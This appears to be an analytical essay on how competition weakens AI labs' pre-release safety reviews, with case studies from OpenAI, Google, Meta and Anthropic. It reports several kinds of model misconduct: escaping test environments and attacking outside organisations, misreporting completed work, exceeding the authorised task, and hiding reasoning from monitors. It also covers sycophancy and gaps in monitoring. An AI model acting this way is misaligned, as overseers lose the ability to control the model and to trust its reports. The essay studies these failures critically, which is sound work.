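The effect of the rush on GPT-4o's review is less clear. Employees expected the model to pass, and it did. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a later analysis had found the model too persuasive under OpenAI's own standards, and that safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. In its August system card, OpenAI had rated the model's persuasiveness as "medium", which its rules allowed. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which assessment was better, so the case is good evidence of a hurried review but weaker evidence that the hurry let a false claim through.

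The *Journal* also reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference to draw attention away from their larger rival. OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before the conference opened, which fits that explanation, though the explanation comes from unnamed people.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the testing. Some of those testing o3, a model released that month, had less than a week. People with knowledge of the matter blamed the shorter testing on competition with Google, Meta and Musk's xAI.

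Testers had about six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One told the *Financial Times* that they had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months in. A one-week test using the same methods would presumably have missed those abilities, and the reviewers would have received a clean report.

OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defense has some merit. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and by 2025 companies were releasing models more often, so each one tended to be a smaller step from the last. If every model had been tested for six months, several successors would have been ready before the first one launched.

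But automation mainly speeds up existing tests, and the worry about GPT-4 was that its testers needed time to discover what to look for. METR, a non-profit that tests models, wrote that its own testing of o3 was relatively brief, used only simple tools, and probably did not show the model's full ability. Because METR put its name to that criticism, it is more useful than another anonymous complaint, although it concerns outside testing and not OpenAI's own.

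The newspaper's report describes a trend rather than a single launch decision, and it does not identify any claim that a reviewer wrongly accepted. Shorter testing makes such mistakes more likely, but we cannot tell from it how many occurred.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report for every major new public model more powerful than existing ones. It made similar promises to the G7 countries later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

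Google said on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming", but the report had not appeared a week later. Google had let British government testers examine earlier models, but it did not answer when asked whether it had let them or their American counterparts examine this one. It published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

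The document was late, but the internal review may not have been. Google says it did the tests in time, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary. A company can review a model carefully and then take three weeks to edit the results for publication. This case is therefore clearer evidence of a broken promise about disclosure than of a bad review.

Late publication still affects the review, because reviewers who know that critics will read the evidence on launch day have a reason to ask the critics' questions first. If the report comes out three weeks later, customers are already using the model and the company has much more to lose by admitting a mistake. Like Google, OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. Critics also found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

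Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly because they wanted to dominate the field. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also blamed pressure to be first. Both were inferring Google's motive from outside the company, though they may well be right.

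### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, about a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the update could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Users posted examples online, including one in which the model praised someone for stopping their medication.

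OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how this happened. Before the launch, the results of the company's standard automated tests looked good, and a small share of users given the update seemed to like it better than other users liked the old version. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off.

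OpenAI then gave the numbers more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision, but did not name the person who made it.

The testers had little evidence to support their worries about the model's tone and style. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern. A manager weighing a vague feeling against thousands of satisfied users would naturally side with the users, much as Pentagon approvers usually accepted the service's cost estimate.

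The user data were also much weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model will usually get better reactions. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the training that kept sycophancy in check. Because it had trained the model to please users and then judged the training by whether users were pleased, a favourable result was nearly guaranteed, even if the model had become worse in ways users would not notice at once.

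Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years, so reviewers could have detected it before launch with existing methods. OpenAI says its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Reviewers could have asked each version a hundred questions in which the user is plainly wrong and counted how often it agreed, which would have taken perhaps a few days.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing its release. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy, and let some volunteers try updates early.

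The promise to block launches matters most because it shifts the burden of proof. Under the old process, uneasy testers needed numbers to stop a launch. There is some evidence that OpenAI meant the promise, although such promises are easy to make just after an embarrassment. The company gave deception as one of its reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

### The emails about monitoring

In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested them. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no further security measures. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the exchange for the *New York Times* in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*.

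Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody had instructed them to do so.

The evidence for the exchange is better than in most of these cases, because the reporters saw messages written before anyone knew the outcome. The two employees are anonymous, though, and readers have not seen the full emails. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report discloses. OpenAI did not dispute the exchange in the reply the newspaper printed. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

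It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because staff would still have had to see the alert and act in time. According to the full report, as reprinted by DT Next, OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. This suggests the employees were right about the gap in monitoring.

After the attack, OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring of internal use, despite the extra computing power this took, and it could probably have done much of this earlier. The executives may have thought the expense and delay too great for a danger that had not yet appeared. That would have been defensible if they had written down the risk they were accepting. Instead, according to the report, they responded to a safety warning by reminding people of the schedule.

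The same employees said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months, including questions about the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly each time. Outside researchers at the security firm Hacktron had a similar experience after they found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. The company's security chief initially called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

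Employees told the *Times* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the security chief made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's published rules describe in some detail who decides on a release, but these executives were deciding how to run the tests that come before it. Testing a model without enough monitoring can do harm whatever the reviewers later decide about the release.

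### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters revealed a Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. This internal document set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child. They also allowed it to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false information about a public figure if it said the information was untrue.

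Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were wrong, contradicted the company's policies and should never have been there.

The passages on children seem deliberate. The document forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable but permitted some romantic talk with minors, so somebody had thought about where the line should be, and several departments accepted the result. Meta could point out that the document set the minimum a chatbot had to meet and stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily good ones, but a legal and ethical review ought to check that minimum.

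One can only guess why so many people approved the 200-page document, since Reuters did not report that anyone inside had objected. Each department may have read the parts closest to its own work and assumed that another had checked the rest. Lawyers might have checked whether a passage was illegal and policy staff whether it was consistent with other rules, while nobody considered whether a parent would be appalled. Adding reviewers can then weaken a review, because each approval makes the next person less worried.

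Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had criticised managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. A US senator opened an investigation within a day or so of the report. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers.

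Meta needed a different remedy from the one OpenAI needed for its monitoring. At OpenAI, employees saw the problem but executives did not act on it, whereas the people responsible for spotting the problem at Meta signed the document, as far as anyone has reported.

### Which cases show a porous review

Only some of these cases count as porous review, in which reviewers who could reject unrealistic claims regularly let them through.

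| Case | What went wrong | Motive, and who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Microsoft bypassed the review | None reported for the test |
| Model in Murati's testimony | Near miss; she had it reviewed | None reported |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Hurried review | Getting ahead of Google; unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Hurried review | Competition; unnamed sources |
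| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late disclosure | Competition; inferred by critics |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Approver overrode testers' doubts | Good user reactions; OpenAI |
| Monitoring of models, 2026 | Executives rejected a warning | Release date; messages seen by reporters |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reviewers approved bad rules | More use of chatbots; employees |

Meta's chatbot rules are probably the clearest example of reviewers approving something they had the authority to reject. The staff needed no further evidence to see what was wrong with the passages. The example is imperfect, because a rule about what a chatbot may do is a judgement and not a factual claim. But by approving the document, the staff endorsed the claim that these standards were acceptable for a product that children use, and Meta abandoned that claim as soon as a journalist asked about it.

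The GPT-4o update fits the definition almost as well. OpenAI treated favourable user reactions as good evidence about the model's behaviour, even though its own testers had raised doubts that it could have checked. The monitoring dispute, as the employees described it, also fits, because the executives had the authority to add safeguards or delay the tests and had been specifically warned that the existing arrangements were inadequate.

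"Regularly" is the hardest part of the definition to establish. One bad update does not show a pattern, particularly as OpenAI had made several other updates to GPT-4o without a comparable failure. The monitoring dispute comes closest to showing one, because employees described months of similar warnings. But the public has only the employees' account of how often the company responded badly, and no count of how often it responded well.

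Microsoft ran the Indian test without waiting for the safety board's judgment. The board was not persuaded to accept a weak claim, so more skilled reviewers would not have helped. A technical lock that kept the model off public servers until the board approved it might have helped. In the hurried cases, the reviewers mainly needed more time, and it is unclear whether they accepted anything false.

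Competition probably played a part in most of these decisions, but few of the sources show it directly. The best evidence comes from the two cases of hurried testing at OpenAI, where people with knowledge of the company said rivals were the reason. Nobody has published a message in which an executive orders a shorter review because of a competitor. The 2026 emails come closest, but they reportedly mention a release date, not a rival. A company with no competitors might still set a release date and dislike missing it, as the rush of drug approvals before holidays suggests.

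These cases are also weak evidence of how often reviews fail, because failures become public more readily than successes. An employee has a reason to call a reporter after executives ignore a warning, but there is usually nothing to leak if a manager fixes the problem. Some failures stay hidden too, especially if they hurt nobody.

Suppose a company's reviewers face 35 bad proposals over several years, stop 30 and let five through. If outsiders hear about four of the five failures but only one of the 30 successes, the review will appear to fail 80% of the time, although its real failure rate is about 14%.

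## Whether a company holds a model back when its rivals do not

A review can find a real danger and still change nothing if the executives who read it decide that waiting is pointless because their rivals won't wait. They can launch the model for this reason even if they fully understand the risk and believe nothing false.

The argument for launching has four steps:

1. Holding a model back costs the company money and influence.
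2. Rivals will release equally dangerous models whatever the company does.
3. Holding the model back therefore makes the world no safer.
4. A rule that tells the company to wait should therefore lapse when its rivals do not wait.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written parts of this argument into their safety frameworks. The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others, and both companies have sometimes acted against it.

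### What waiting costs

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release a powerful model because he worried about its risks. Months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and drew the public's attention, as Futurism recounts. Anthropic still went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. But one success doesn't show that waiting is commercially safe, because a company that waited and then ran out of money would not be around to serve as an example.

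Companies also worry about losing their place in research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the company is pursuing AI that can improve itself because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at both companies hope stronger models will work out how to make later models safe. A company that fell behind might therefore also lose the chance to do the most useful safety research. This concern has some merit, since researchers cannot study the flaws of a model they do not have, but it is a much better reason to build a model than to sell it before the testers are satisfied.

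### Whether rivals would release anyway

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons. Days earlier Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI therefore could not count on its closest rival to wait.

However, a rival's release can depend on the company's own. Chinese developers often copy American models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers, so the Center for AI Safety expects a slowdown in the United States to slow them too. A company that releases a model early may help create the competition it later cites as a reason not to wait. It can't prevent that competition alone, though, because developers can copy a different American model.

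Holding a model back for a few months can be valuable even when a rival is certain to catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #163*, Anthropic offered it to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix important software before anyone released such a model widely. If a rival had launched a similar model three months later, attackers would have found fewer flaws left to exploit.

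### Whether one more dangerous model adds risk

The argument for launching is most convincing when a rival already sells a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack. If the company's own model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can use the rival's instead, so the refusal achieves little.

This argument is less convincing if the rival's safeguards usually work. Suppose each company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, independently of the other's. Then 10% of attackers succeed when one model is on sale, and 1 − 0.9² = 19% succeed when they can try two. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the same tricks often work on several models.

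The argument is weakest for harm that a model causes when nobody asked it to. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident this year, adding a second model with the same independent risk nearly doubles the chance of at least one incident, to 1.99%. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and the attack would have been just as harmful if a rival's models had been doing the same elsewhere.

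### Whether restraint influences anyone

Anthropic hoped its safety framework would start a "race to the top", and it reported some success when it revised the policy in February 2026. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, that some companies had added filters against biological weapons, and that the frameworks had helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI notes in its own framework that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that its way of choosing which dangers to track draws partly on Meta's framework.

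Anthropic also hoped that test results showing danger would persuade others to act, but this worked less well. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government prioritized economic growth, and President Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world a hoax.

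Buyers show little sign of rewarding caution. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned before launching its Astra model that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers will tend to notice these interruptions more than the attacks the safeguards prevent. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, while another considered the company's warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

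So far, restraint seems to have changed what rivals write in their policies more than when they launch their models.

### Whether the rule should lapse

Suppose two companies are each about to launch a risky model. If both wait, each gains 10, counting money and safety together. If both launch, each gains 4. If only one launches, it gains 8 and the other gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival will wait with probability *p* should also wait if

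*10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)*

which is true when *p* is above two-thirds. Both companies would prefer a world in which they both wait, but either will launch if it has enough doubt about the other.

If launching alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each company would do better by launching, whatever it expected its rival to do. An unconditional promise to wait would let the rival get 12 by launching. A promise to wait only as long as the rival waits would work better, because the rival would get 10 by waiting and 4 by launching.

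A rule for holding models back may therefore work even if it lapses when rivals release theirs, but only if each company can see what the others are doing. Its success also depends heavily on what a company must prove before the rule lapses.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause lets a company relax its own safety requirements because of what a rival has released. OpenAI announced one in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that month. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger, but only if it:

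- has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to show this.

These are fairly strict conditions. If two companies both had this clause, neither could use it to undercut the other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But the least careful company in the industry could still lower the minimum for everyone. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of attacks and a new rival's stopped 50%, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 51%, and only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would keep it from doing so.

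A less prominent passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more than the competitor clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what rivals have already released and how well they protect it. A rival's launch could therefore make approval easier without OpenAI invoking the competitor clause. The passage does not require OpenAI to tell the public when this happens.

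The clause was still in the version that OpenAI cited when it cleared Astra for release on September 1, 2026, although the company had already begun rewriting the framework. OpenAI justified the release by the quality of Astra's safeguards and did not mention rivals. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy regulators, forbids deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, with no exception for competitors. That rule could therefore stop a release that the competitor clause would permit, depending on what OpenAI considers acceptable.

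### Anthropic's dropped promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains. But version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

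Anthropic says in its new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

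Anthropic also had a practical reason to change the old policy, which would eventually have required protections that no company could provide alone. For example, researchers at RAND had concluded that security that could stop the most capable national intelligence services was not currently possible. Anthropic considered defining the future requirements so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Avoiding this is a respectable reason for changing the policy, because reviewers who learn to interpret one strict rule loosely may start to do the same with others.

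The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic gave up the promise before it had prevented a launch. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. The table compares these commitments with OpenAI's rule.

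| What rivals are doing | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They are well behind | Full safeguards required | Must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| They are level and careful | Full safeguards required | Must delay until its protections match or exceed theirs |
| They are level and careless | May lower safeguards, under conditions | No commitment to delay |

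When it is unsure about its rivals, OpenAI must keep its full safeguards, but Anthropic has no commitment to delay. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival has been careless. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful, and it admits that it will often lack this information. One careless competitor also frees it from its promise to match the careful ones.

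Anthropic still promises some protections whatever its rivals do, including filters to block help with biological weapons. In April it also added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though any company is always free to do so. The old promise was useful because an executive who wanted to launch without adequate protections would have had to break it or point to a rival that had gone first.

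### The critics' case

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The Center called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while retreating from its commitments. The Center pointed to the dropped promise and to Anthropic's pursuit of AI that improves itself. It also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken proposed laws in California and New York.

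The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and founders of Hugging Face and xAI. Some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so their shared complaint is mainly about whether Anthropic keeps its word. A few have commercial reasons to dislike the company, though this doesn't explain why the academics signed.

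Mint summarises the charge as "quietly" stepping back, which seems unfair on this point, since Anthropic announced the change and published its reasons. But the critics are right that the company stepped back. Investors who bought shares in November were buying into a company with fewer obligations to stop than it had a year earlier.

Amodei had already answered a similar list of complaints from another critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these were significant sacrifices but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin's list included a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company believes that, it will find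 it very hard to accept any delay that would put it second.

### Astra and Mythos

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. It stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release.

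OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

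OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28 and was selling Astra as GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, less than six weeks after the first warning. OpenAI had evidence that the safeguards had improved in the meantime. In tests that tried to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the older model, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of cases to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, and Astra never did.

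OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, although it regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). So it gave up some business while Anthropic was publicly declining to pause. This shows that a company will sometimes wait alone, but not that one would wait for six months.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos in April for much the same reason. By then its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Because that growth came before the restriction, it shows that Anthropic could afford to wait, but it doesn't show that waiting cost the company nothing. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The company had no choice, so that withdrawal is not evidence of restraint.

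### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back in late September. The model had roughly the same flaw as the imagined model that reports finishing work it has not done. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

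Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. OpenAI therefore rejected the model for faults that customers might have taken weeks to discover, even though they would probably have noticed the improvement at once.

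The rejection cost less than it sounds, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra. The Center for AI Safety reported concerns that this model's misbehaviour was harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's count of 19 unauthorised actions during hacking tests does not help to compare the two Astra models, because most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

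The delay may have hurt OpenAI, but it did not leave the company far behind. By November 19 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, at most about seven weeks after GPT-6.1 could first have launched. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, the new model matched Anthropic's latest on one index of ability and was three points behind on another.

### Review or public scrutiny

OpenAI had reasons to look cautious that autumn. On September 9 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a post that he was resigning from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The post drew more than 170 million views. Both companies were expected to go public, and experts told the Associated Press that calls for caution might win them political influence and appeal to investors (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

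OpenAI was also losing safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but added that more researchers would have left without it. The risk of resignations gives executives a commercial reason to listen to reviewers.

The difference in test results between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra explains OpenAI's decisions better than public scrutiny alone. OpenAI launched the first model in the same two weeks as Coxon's post and held back the second at the end of the month. If public alarm had been the only consideration, it would probably have held back both. However, the alarm had grown by the end of the month, and OpenAI had another embarrassment to deal with. On September 20, a model in training got past the company's network controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI then stopped training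 and testing its strongest models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Most likely, the reviewers found the faults and the scrutiny made it easier for executives to act on them. McNicol found that Pentagon estimates were more realistic when money was plentiful. OpenAI was similarly comfortable, with a recent model already on sale and a public likely to applaud the delay. A better test would be a company refusing to release a model when it had nothing else to sell and nobody outside was asking it to hold back.

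### Warnings about unreleased models

In late November, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report on the concerns of OpenAI and Anthropic employees about unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, which relays the report, some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some staff thought new training should stop, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

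OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic's answer is more revealing, because a company that refuses to sell a model but lets its engineers use it all day avoids the risks of customers using it but keeps many of the others.

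The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how common their view is. But at least one critic has spoken openly. David Robinson, the lead writer of the system card for Astra, resigned from OpenAI in October. Robinson wrote that the companies were not being nearly careful enough, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson blamed culture more than missing rules, which suggests that stricter frameworks would not have satisfied Robinson, who had seen how OpenAI used its own.

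### Proposals for joint limits

If companies launch mainly because they expect their rivals to launch, an agreement could help by making each company more confident that the others will wait, or by making it less profitable to launch alone.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies, including itself, prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Futurism objected that stopping now would cement Anthropic's dominance. Any joint pause faces this difficulty. The two imaginary companies gained equally from waiting, but in practice the leader keeps its lead, and the company in second place may prefer the risk of continuing.

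The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reports. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Notebookcheck points out that the statement did not ask anyone to stop, and that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies. Signing it required little of them and changed nobody's incentive to launch that month. But if the tools existed, a company could check whether a rival had stopped training, which would make a promise to wait for as long as others do much more believable. Companies have also discussed auditing each other, which could serve the same purpose sooner.

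Amodei went further on September 12 and called for development to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Amodei also wanted outside evaluation of models, which would help American companies trust each other, as well as tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation. The export controls and the action against distillation are meant to answer the objection that China would overtake American companies during a slowdown, since they would reduce what a Chinese rival could gain by carrying on.

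A law could deter careless companies from launching first by putting at risk the sales they hope to win. Under a draft bill that Anthropic gave to some congressional offices, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that the bill would also override state laws without creating a strong enough national standard. If so, it could leave companies with fewer reasons to wait than they have now.

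## How to tell whether a company's review is porous

When a company's review is porous, unrealistic claims regularly get past the reviewers, so executives may launch a risky model without knowing how risky it is. Executives at another company may know exactly what risk they are taking and launch anyway because their rivals will do the same. The two companies look much the same from outside, since each publishes a system card and launches roughly on time. Telling them apart requires examining how each company reached its decisions, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

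### Eight things to measure

| Measure | Who can see it | What would count against the review |
|---|---|---|
| How often review changes, delays or stops a proposal | Insiders; outsiders hear of a few cases | Years of approvals with only the wording changed |
| Whose estimate prevails when testers and the product team disagree | Approver, board, auditors | The product team nearly always wins |
| Forecasts made at approval, compared with later incidents | Staff; outsiders, if the company publishes its forecasts | Results are usually worse than forecast |
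| When the company fixed the launch date, and when test results arrived | Staff, sometimes reporters | Bad results never move the date |
| Time to build a model and time to check it | Staff, evaluators working inside the company | Each model launches with more open questions than the last |
| Whether reviewers' pay or promotion depends on launches | Board, personnel staff | Reviewers who object earn less or leave |
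| Objections and replies, with dates | Staff, board, auditors | Replies are missing or came after the decision |
| Safety requirements before and after a rival's launch | Anyone, for published rules; staff, for practice | Requirements loosen soon after rivals launch |

A company can do well on most of these measures without having a good review. For instance, a team that knows its reviewers like to find something can leave an obvious flaw in the proposal for them. The reviewers remove the flaw, which is recorded as a real change, but they approve the claim that should have worried them.

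Disputes over estimates are harder to stage. At the Pentagon, the service's figure prevailed in six of eight recorded disputes, and an AI company could also record whose figure prevails. The product team may have won because it was right, so somebody needs to check a few months later whose figure was closer. If the testers usually lost even though their figures were usually closer, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

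Forecasts are probably the best measure of the eight, because they can be checked against later events. Suppose approvers record a median estimate for each of ten releases, such as how often the model will report finishing work it has not done. If the estimates are honest, each result is as likely to be better than estimated as worse, so there is about a 1% chance (11 in 1,024) that nine or more of the ten turn out worse. But a company that stops looking for incidents will appear to have forecast well, and one that greatly expands its monitoring, as OpenAI did in 2026, may look worse than it is. Teams may also make their forecasts too pessimistic once they know somebody will check them.

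A launch date set before the results arrive is weak evidence of a porous review, because every company has to plan its launches. It is more suspicious if bad results never move the date, though the company may have a safer version ready to launch instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A stronger sign is that sign-off usually comes only a day or two after the last important result, which is too little time for reviewers to look closely at the tests behind a reassuring score.

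Reviewers' pay is easy to check on paper, but the written terms can miss other incentives to approve a launch. A company can truthfully say that no reviewer's bonus depends on a launch even if its reviewers hold shares that rise when a launch goes well. It can also quietly promote the agreeable reviewers. A board could compare how reviewers who objected and those who did not fared over the next two years, though a team of ten would be too small for the comparison to prove much.

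A record without objections may mean that nobody had any or that nobody dared to write them down. Boeing's staff survey suggests a way to find out. If a company surveys its reviewers anonymously about a release, and a third report serious doubts that appear nowhere in the file, the file does not reflect what they think. The dates of replies also matter, because a reply written after the decision cannot have influenced it.

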